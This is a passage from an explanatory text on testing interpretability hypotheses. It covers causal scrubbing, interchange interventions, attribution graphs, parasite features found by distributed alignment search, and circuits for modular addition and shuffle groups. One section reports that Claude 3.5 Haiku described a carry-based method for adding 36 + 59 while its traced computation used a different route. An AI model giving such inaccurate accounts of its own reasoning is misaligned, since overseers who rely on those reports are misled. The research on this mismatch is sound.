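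In every row, the last figure is within two points of the product of the other three. Fairly small errors in each part of an explanation can therefore combine into a large one. The fourth account scores highest, but the researchers preferred the fifth because it is more specific about what the first-layer heads do.

The standard explanation correctly identifies a route through the model, but the induction heads in this model also use a lot of other information. The 35% can't be compared with the bracket scores because the baseline is different. Even within one task, it's hard to say what a given percentage means. Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, later said it was a substantial mistake to have thought these numbers had a clear meaning, and suggested treating the explanations as "partially correct". Shlegeris proposed judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing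 inputs that fool the network.

In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results. The team had also got mediocre scores for the circuit that chooses names in GPT-2. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months later, and Shlegeris came to doubt that anyone would find very faithful explanations of networks larger than toy models.

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

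In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up, the same team state that their test can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. One reason is that errors can cancel. Suppose a program should add a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1, each half the time. The program adds them correctly and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. Someone claims that it ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number at random:

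| Last number | Share of cases | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by the same value | 50% | 2 |
| 1 replaced by −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 replaced by 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false claim recovers 100% of the loss. Two networks can also have the same average loss but compute different functions. If every correct answer is 0, a network that outputs sin(x) and one that outputs cos(x) have the same mean squared error over a full cycle, although their outputs differ at almost every x.

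Checking each example separately would expose both mistakes, and Redwood's researchers later began to do this. They defend using the average because it is often what they want to explain. A network's output may contain random interference between features, and an explanation of why the network usually does well shouldn't have to reproduce it. This is reasonable for explaining only average performance on the test data. But an effect that cancels out there may not cancel out on new data, so the average is a poor guide to how the network will generalise.

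A hypothesis can also pass too easily because it is vague. The claim "the transformer's output depends on whether the brackets balance" permits only swaps between sequences with the same correct answer, so it recovers 100% of the loss but doesn't explain how the transformer works. The researchers prefer more specific hypotheses when other things are equal, but have no agreed way to weigh specificity against score.

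Making a hypothesis more specific can also inflate its score. When the researchers split the horizon head's input in account D into several parts and sampled each from a different sequence, the score rose from 77% to as high as 84%. They think the mixing diluted misleading signals that a single sequence would have preserved, and they don't consider the improvement genuine.

As a remedy, they propose an adversary, a person or program that adds details to a hypothesis and looks for a change in the score. In account D, the adversary could insist on sampling the parts together, which would bring the score back to 77%. In the list example, it could add that the program uses the last number. The error would then be 2 in every case, so the researcher could not detect the mistake from the average and would still have to compare individual outputs. The team also don't know how to combine two hypotheses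 that divide the network into incompatible parts.

### What each test rejects

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both copy activations between runs, and Geiger and colleagues treat causal scrubbing as one application of causal abstraction. In practice, the two tests can give different results. An interchange intervention may change the answer, and the algorithm has to predict the new answer, as it did with 14. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave every variable in the account unchanged.

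Suppose someone claims that all three hidden neurons in the adding network carry the whole input, and that the output depends on the copy in L3. Causal scrubbing can replace the neurons' activations only with activations from an identical input, so nothing changes and the claim passes. It fails under an interchange intervention on L3, because the output should be 15 if the claim is true, but the network gives 14. Interchange intervention accuracy also compares outputs one case at a time, so errors can't cancel out as they do in an average loss.

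Causal scrubbing is stricter in a different way, because it gives each route its own copy of the input. The researcher can send a head's output on one sequence to one later head and its output on another sequence to a different later head. In an ordinary interchange intervention, the first head has a single value that all later parts receive. Mixing outputs this way can expose errors that ordinary swaps miss, but the number of routes, and therefore the computing time, can grow exponentially with the size of the account.

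The result can also depend on how many parts the researcher swaps at once. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions* describes a network that answers by majority vote among five identical units, each of which checks whether a number lies between 5 and 10. A false account might claim that two units check only for "at least 5", two check only for "at most 10", one checks both, and the answer is yes if at least four units agree. This account correctly predicts that changing a single unit never changes the network's answer. Early versions of the interchange method changed one variable at a time, so they would have accepted it. Newer versions allow researchers to change several units together, which refutes it.

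As researchers normally run them, neither test checks the intermediate values of the computation. An account with an invented step can therefore pass both, as long as that step never affects the output. It would fail the full definition of causal abstraction, which also requires the intermediate values to match. To apply that definition, a researcher has to specify τ for every variable, which means saying how the network encodes each one.

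## Two-digit addition: when an intervention test passes for the wrong reason

The adding network in the last section had only three hidden neurons, so a researcher could test every simple claim about what each one carried. Large language models have far more neurons, but they can add numbers too and describe how they did it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared one such description with the model's computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

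The researchers traced the computation and found a different method. One group of components produced an estimate near 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and the two results together gave 95. This method doesn't need a carry, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. Once the estimate has narrowed the sum to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit determines which one is the sum.

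Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer both in the conversation and in a sum given on its own, and found the same components. They explain the mismatch between the model's description and its computation by saying that it learned the two separately. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. The model's description is a narrative explanation, and it is plausible because the school method also gives 95.

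### How an attribution graph traces a sum

The tracing method comes from a companion paper by the same team, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Single MLP neurons are often hard to interpret, so the team trains a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with units that are easier to interpret, called features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at any one token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

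Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement agreed with the original about the next token on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers make the copy exact for that prompt. They freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run, and they add error terms that supply whatever the transcoder missed (a later section returns to these). Every direct influence of one feature on another is then linear:

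influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The total input to a feature is the sum of the influences on it. If three earlier features contribute 4, 1 and −2, the input is 3, and the feature is active if 3 is above its threshold. An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences, from the tokens of the prompt to the answer. The full graph can have millions of links, so the researchers delete the weak ones. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. They then name the remaining features by hand and group similar ones together.

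Naming features is usually the weak point, for the reasons discussed with 4e:55, but names can be checked much better in two-digit addition. The researchers tested each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so for these prompts they know everything the feature responds to. Some features respond to a property of one number, such as ending in 9 or being near 36. Others work like entries in an addition table, and respond only to a particular pair of final digits, such as 6 in one number and 9 in the other.

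There is a mathematical reason why the model needs something like these table entries. Suppose that a feature receives a separate contribution from each number, u(a) from the first and v(b) from the second. Then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be above its threshold for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so its values for these two pairs would add up to more than twice the threshold. Its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same amount, so the feature would also be active for at least one of those pairs. No feature can therefore detect a sum in one step, and the network needs an intermediate step between copying the two numbers and recognising their total.

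### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. After fixing the names and groups of the features, they reversed the sign of one group and observed the other features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Reversing the features for the rough size of either number disrupted the estimate but did not change the last digit.

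The 98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. A more convincing test used a list of academic references, with no plus sign in the text. One entry cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model correctly predicted the year 1995. The volume numbers count up from 1959, so this also requires adding a 6 to a 9, and the same table feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

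These tests have limits. A feature's activation is normally zero or positive, so reversing a feature gives it a value it never takes in ordinary use. The researchers also froze attention during the experiments and fixed the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects between features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answers. They also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The evidence for the two paths is good, but it doesn't rule out a carry in the part of the computation that the graph leaves out.

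### The search for a carry in Llama

Other models may add differently. MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods that Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, includes the hypothesis that a model uses the method taught in school, with a variable inside the model for the carry. This variable is 1 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. We can test this with the interchange interventions of the last section. If we take the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, and put it into 27 + 64, where it should be 1, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

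The difficulty is knowing what to swap, because the carry could be spread over thousands of neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for it automatically. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe the procedure, which for a single variable goes as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a token, and convert the activation h there into a new list of numbers, z = Wh, where W is an invertible matrix.
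2. Do this for both problems, and replace the first number in the z of 27 + 64 with the first number in the z of 18 + 11.
3. Convert the result back with W⁻¹, put it into the run on 27 + 64, and let the model finish.
4. Adjust W so that the answer the algorithm predicts, 81, becomes more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.

After repeating this with many other pairs, the researcher tests the alignment map W on new pairs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually allow W to be only a rotation, which turns the axes but preserves every length and angle. They are then searching for a single direction that carries the variable.

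Mueller and colleagues could not locate the carry in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations, although the model gets over 99% of these sums right. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activation and then applies another linear map to only the first two coordinates of the result. After they trained this map on 34,400 pairs of sums, the swaps changed the answers as the carry hypothesis predicts, most reliably at layer 20.

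Sutter and colleagues argue that the map had found what they call a parasite feature, although by the usual standard this result would count as finding the carry.

### How a map can join two unrelated directions

Their proof includes a formula for what the swap does to the activation:

h′ = h_base + [r·(h_source − h_base)] w

Here r is the first row of W and w is the first column of W⁻¹. The swap reads the difference between the two runs along r and adds that multiple of w to the base run. If W is a rotation, r and w are the same, so the swap has to write along the direction it reads. For other invertible maps, the only requirement is that r·w = 1, so w can include any amount of an unrelated direction.

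Their clearest example is a deliberately absurd one. In English, a verb agrees with its subject in number, not gender: both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" take "is". Suppose that one number in the model's activation, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. Another, n, determines the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above it. The model doesn't use g to choose the verb. Now let the map read along g and write along both:

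| | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −1 | −1 | is |
| Source: "the woman" | 1 | −1 | is |
| Difference that the map reads | 2 | | |
| What it adds to the base | 2 | 2 | |
| Base after the swap | 1 | 1 | are |

The swap makes the subject's gender control the verb, although neither sentence would produce "are" by itself. Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron that records gender and has no outgoing weights, like unit B in the toy refusal network. This doesn't change the model's output on any input, yet someone using the right map can now find gender controlling the verb. They trained a map of their slightly richer kind on the language model Pythia-1b, and it linked the subject's gender to the verb.

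The paper also proves a theorem about when such a map exists. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, and another must steer the output when an activation moves far enough along it. The spread within each group must also be small compared with the distance between the groups. If these conditions hold, some invertible linear map makes the network pass the swap test for an algorithm in which the group controls the output, even if the two directions are unrelated when the network runs normally.

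The last condition is that the map can amplify differences enough to change the answer. Suppose that along the separating direction, sums with a carry lie at least 1.8 from sums without one, and sums of the same kind lie within 0.2 of each other. Along the steering direction, every sum lies between −1 and 1, and the answer changes by 10 only beyond 2 or −2. To be sure of working, a swap between the two kinds needs a push of more than 3, while a swap within one kind must push by less than 1. A map that doubles differences along the separating direction gives a push of at least 3.6 between kinds and at most 0.4 within a kind, so every swap succeeds. A rotation can't amplify, and if the two directions are perpendicular, it converts at most half of the separation into a push. Here that is about 1, well short of the 3 needed. This would explain why the richer map succeeded with the carry where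 rotations had failed.

The proof also assumes that the network's ordinary answers match the algorithm's, because for a swap within one group it shows only that the answer stays the same. The gender account violates this assumption by predicting "are" after "the woman" in an ordinary sentence, so anyone could reject it without looking inside the model. (In the experiment, swaps between subjects of the same gender only had to leave the verb unchanged.) The carry account is harder to reject because its predictions match Llama's ordinary answers exactly.

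### Evidence that the carry is a parasite

Sutter and colleagues plotted the two numbers that the map treats specially, then moved randomly chosen sums to points all over this plane and recorded how the answer changed. Before being moved, sums with and without a carry formed two groups along one diagonal. Both groups lay in a central region, and moving a sum to any point in that region left its answer unchanged. Moving a sum along the other diagonal, in either direction, changed its answer by 10. The diagonal that separated the inputs was therefore different from the one that changed the output, as with gender and the verb.

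They made the same plot for a variable that a competent model should use, whether the subject is singular or plural. In this plot, prompts with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects in the plural region.

A more persuasive experiment kept the same task and layer but trained the map to make the carry change the answer by n instead of 10. This worked for every n from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Nobody thinks that a carry adds 7 to a sum, yet the method can find one that does, so its success in finding one that adds 10 is hardly evidence of how the network adds.

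Finally, they removed the two-dimensional subspace from the activation and let Llama continue:

| Intervention at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The map's subspace removed | 98.8% |
| A random two-dimensional subspace removed (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry. If the subspace had held the only copy of the carry, removing it could have made nearly half of the sums wrong. Instead, accuracy fell by about three sums in a thousand, slightly more than when a random subspace was removed.

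Self-repair weakens this test, as the researchers acknowledge. Llama could normally use the carry in this subspace and switch to a backup when the subspace is removed, just as GPT-2 small has backup name movers. The result therefore shows only that Llama can do without the subspace. The experiment with other values of n doesn't have this weakness, because it removes nothing.

Llama might still have a carry variable, encoded in a way that no linear map can extract. Going back to rotations doesn't solve the problem either. In GPT-2 medium, a plain rotation linked gender to the verb about as well as the richer map did. At its best layer, the rotation multiplied the odds of the wrong verb form by about 12.

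### The dispute over illusions

A closely related warning dates from 2023. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + 1h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every x, so it is called dormant. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for x = 5, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

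They found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. The S-inhibition heads signal the repeated name's position to the name movers through the residual stream. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them and contributes almost nothing to the task. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in this MLP that seemed to carry the position. The MLP's output weights ignore at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space, so there is plenty of room for directions with no effect. The table compares this direction with one in the residual stream, where the signal really does pass:

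| What the researchers patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

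Above 100%, the model's output on average favors the other name, which is the aim of the patch. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a component of the direction that can't influence the output in an ordinary run. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

The finding is also relevant to where models store facts. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in an MLP. When they removed the part of that direction that the output weights ignore, the interventions hardly raised the probability of the new fact. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This would explain more specifically why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

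Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the same test to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the toy network. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the correct answer would count as an illusion.

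This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because it leaves the remaining part at its shortened length. Rescaling that part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, gives 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

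The more general argument in the reply is sound. Activations vary with the input in many directions, and nothing stops some of that variation from lying where later weights ignore it. A genuine representation will therefore usually overlap with the ignored part, and the overlap alone is no reason to reject it. The result for the whole MLP is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on dividing a direction into parts. If the MLP normally passed on the position of the name, copying its entire activation from the other sentence should have had some effect in the right direction, and it had none. (The MLP could contain two signals that always cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many layers would.)

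Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would report as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share such a signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by almost half matters. That disagreement is about a weak result, but the carry in Llama scored high on the test, so a stricter pass mark would not have ruled it out.

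### Freedom in the map and values outside the normal range

A high score is weaker evidence when the map is more flexible. In 2025 Denis Sutter and others showed that, under certain assumptions, a map that can be any reversible function can match any network to any algorithm. Such a map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The parasite features show that linear maps have a weaker form of the same problem. But a map that is too restricted will miss variables that the network encodes in a more complicated way, so no choice of map avoids both problems.

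One possible check for false matches is whether the intervention puts the network in an unnatural state. Grant and colleagues show that interventions often do. Suppose that the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. In real models, Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

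They distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones. A change v to the activations h is harmless to the next step of the computation if it has no effect once multiplied by the next weights W, so that W(h + v) = Wh. It is pernicious if it activates a route that the network doesn't normally use, or changes behaviour in a way that the experiment doesn't measure. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty during the search that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, the penalty reduced the departure without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

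The toy network of Makelov and colleagues would fail such a check because its second unit is never 2 in an ordinary run, but a parasite feature might pass. In the gender example, the swap moved "the man" to g = 1 and n = 1, where "the women next to the counter" would naturally lie, so the resulting state is normal even though the swap produced it in an unusual way. Sutter and colleagues make the same point about steering directions that are active in ordinary use.

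### Checks for a swap that works

There is further evidence, for example, for the direction in GPT-2's residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found that it clearly separates the two orders of names, and that the heads known to send the position signal write to it. They also calculated the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, without using the search. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random ones. Evidence from the heads that send the signal, the heads that receive it and the trained map therefore supports roughly the same direction. These checks relied on a circuit that Wang and colleagues had already worked out, and no circuit has been worked out for most behaviours.

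Other checks need less prior knowledge. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend several for edits to a model's features that apply equally well here. An edit that changes nothing should have no effect, and an unrelated edit of the same size should not produce the same result. The replacement values should occur naturally, and the researcher should measure effects on other behaviour and test for alternative routes. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a feature can still be useful for controlling a model even when the account of its mechanism is wrong.

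Two more checks follow from the Llama experiments. The researcher should train the same kind of map on an algorithm that nobody believes the model uses, such as one in which the carry adds 7, and report both scores. If the false algorithm scores as well as the proposed one, the swaps don't support the proposal. The researcher should also plot where unaltered inputs lie. If the model uses the variable, each of these inputs should already lie on the side that produces its normal output.

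Removing the variable is still worthwhile if the experimenter keeps backups from taking over, for example by freezing the later attention heads, as path patching does. If the variable really represents the carry, removing it should then cause errors in sums that carry, such as 27 + 64, but not in sums that don't, such as 18 + 11.

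## Modular addition and finite groups: formulas found in small networks

The carry in Llama is hard to test partly because nobody has a complete account of how Llama adds. Some researchers therefore study much smaller networks on tasks whose mathematics is fully understood, such as addition modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock work the same way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

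In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but could not add the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The team then found a formula for what the network had learned.

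### Adding angles

The network places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores this angle as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa). To add two numbers it adds their angles, which takes two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

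The output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c, and combine them with the sum:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here, that requires 113 to divide k(a + b − c). Since 113 is prime and larger than k, it must divide a + b − c, so c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. With k = 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the last. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. The identities give 0.62 and 0.78 for the sum, which are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the position of 1. The possible answers then score as follows:

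| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Both added | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

A single frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but modulo 113 the margin would be very small: the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. Using several frequencies widens the gap, since they all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Nanda's network uses five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

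### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first looked for these waves in the weights. The encodings of the 113 numbers consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of those frequencies. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits are close to a combination of ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each of the five frequencies.

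The output weights use ten directions in the activations, each with a frequency w. Along each direction, either cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation across all 1.4 million logits.

Finally, they intervened. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Larger interventions gave these results:

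| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Logits replaced by the formula | 0.00000005 |
| Every frequency removed from the logits except the five | 0.00000007 |
| The ten directions removed from the MLP's activations | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73. The narrative ("it adds angles on a circle"), the formula and the interventions agree better here than in any of the earlier cases. But the formula performs slightly better than the network it describes, so the network must also contain something that slightly worsens its performance and that the formula doesn't explain.

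The formula also helped to explain the sudden jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies and measured the loss throughout training. They found that the circular method developed gradually, mostly between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the network still relied partly on memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose only afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

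### Clocks and pizzas

Adding angles requires multiplying cosines, but a single neuron can't multiply its inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method above the clock algorithm and argued that attention does the multiplying. They trained networks to add modulo 59, and in some they fixed the attention weights so that attention could not multiply. These networks still learned to add, apparently by another method, which Zhong and colleagues named the pizza algorithm.

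The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle:

average = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The average of the points for 6 and 7 lies at 195°, at a distance of 0.97 from the centre (the circle has radius 1). The average for 10 and 3 lies at 15°, on the other side of the centre, at a distance of 0.26. Doubling either angle gives 30°, which is the position of 1. Neurons can do this doubling approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The logit for c is then

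|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the average's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock formula. The first factor is smaller when a and b are far apart on the circle, so the network is less confident about their sum. Opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, average to the centre, which gives no information about their sum, so the network needs circles with other frequencies to add them. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a fixed-attention network's circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

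With one circle isolated, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in this network's logits. The clock formula accounted for 75%, so a formula can explain that much of the variation and still describe the wrong algorithm. In a network with ordinary attention, the logits depended much less on the distance between a and b, as the clock formula predicts.

As Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, networks switched from one pattern to the other at a fairly sharp point. But by a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks in these experiments placed their numbers on circles, so most fitted neither description.

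Later researchers argued that the two algorithms are one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows down the possible answers, and the frequencies together leave only one.

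Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the total input to an MLP neuron is roughly

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)

with the same shift φ for both numbers. This is a sum with no products, so attention has not yet multiplied anything. For each frequency, two dimensions account for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, and the points form the same disc of averages in both networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

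This is good evidence against the idea that attention does the multiplying. The difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits remains, because two networks can pass the same information to their neurons and use it differently afterwards. Whether they run "the same algorithm" depends on how much of the later computation the description includes. The factor cos(w(a + b − c)) appears in both accounts.

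Researchers can also miss a formula by looking for it in the wrong coordinates. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to analyzing the networks with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which are all the numbers except zero. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. The networks had turned multiplication into addition on a circle, so only a few frequencies remained when the researchers used waves over the exponents instead of the numbers.

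### Shuffling five cards

Addition modulo 113 is a group, meaning a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element can be undone. Another group is S₅, the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Several teams trained networks with one hidden layer to output the combined shuffle for each of the 14,400 pairs.

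Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the clock algorithm to every finite group. A representation ρ assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. According to their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and c⁻¹ undoes c. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). For shuffles, the matrix can be a table of zeros and ones that shows where each card goes. Its trace is the number of cards that end up where they started, which is five when c is the right answer and at most three otherwise.

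In their main network, the scores from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the product for the larger representation from the hidden neurons raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts that depended only on a or only on b had no effect, although those parts made up most of the neurons' variation. The account did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices.

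Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons test where single cards end up. Suppose a neuron tests whether the card in fifth place ends up in first place. It gives each place a number:

| Place between the two shuffles | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
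| Number | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first shuffle moves the fifth card to place 2, it contributes −2. If the second shuffle takes the card in place 2 and puts it first, it contributes 2. The total is zero because the places match, so the fifth card ends up first. If the second shuffle takes the card from place 4 instead, the total is −4. This neuron replaces −4 with zero, but a partner with the opposite signs outputs 4, which counts against every answer that puts the fifth card first. The results of 25 such tests, one for each starting place and final place, identify the combined shuffle. (A set of shuffles that all move a given card to the same place is an example of a coset.)

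Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron behaved this way for some family of cosets. Their interventions changed the networks' performance as the account predicted.

### Accuracy bounds for the rival accounts

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both earlier accounts were right about individual neurons but didn't explain how the neurons work together. Both accounts left out the fact that all the neurons in a circuit use the same numbers for the middle places.

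Let v(m) be the number for middle place m. For each card, let s be the place where the first shuffle puts it, and let t be the place where it would have to be for the second shuffle to move it where the proposed answer requires. Apart from a constant and a scale, the commonest multi-card circuit gives the answer the score

− Σ max(0, v(t) − v(s))

summed over the five cards. For the right answer, s and t are the same for every card, so the score is zero. For a wrong answer, they differ for at least two cards. Both s and t run through all five places, so the differences v(t) − v(s) add up to zero. If the five numbers are all different, at least one of these differences must be positive, and the score is negative. The right answer therefore always wins.

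Every pair of shuffles produces the same list of scores, attached to different answers. Checking one pair is therefore enough to check an idealised network that follows the account exactly. Wu and colleagues used this to prove minimum accuracies for real networks, by also bounding how far each one could depart from its idealised version (the next section explains such proofs). For 100 networks trained on S₅, they obtained:

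| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network on every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| Wu's account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

They could not get a useful accuracy bound from the representation account either, since it does not specify how the neurons multiply. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but gave no guarantee for roughly half. They inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the account, for example by using different numbers for the middle places in different neurons. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

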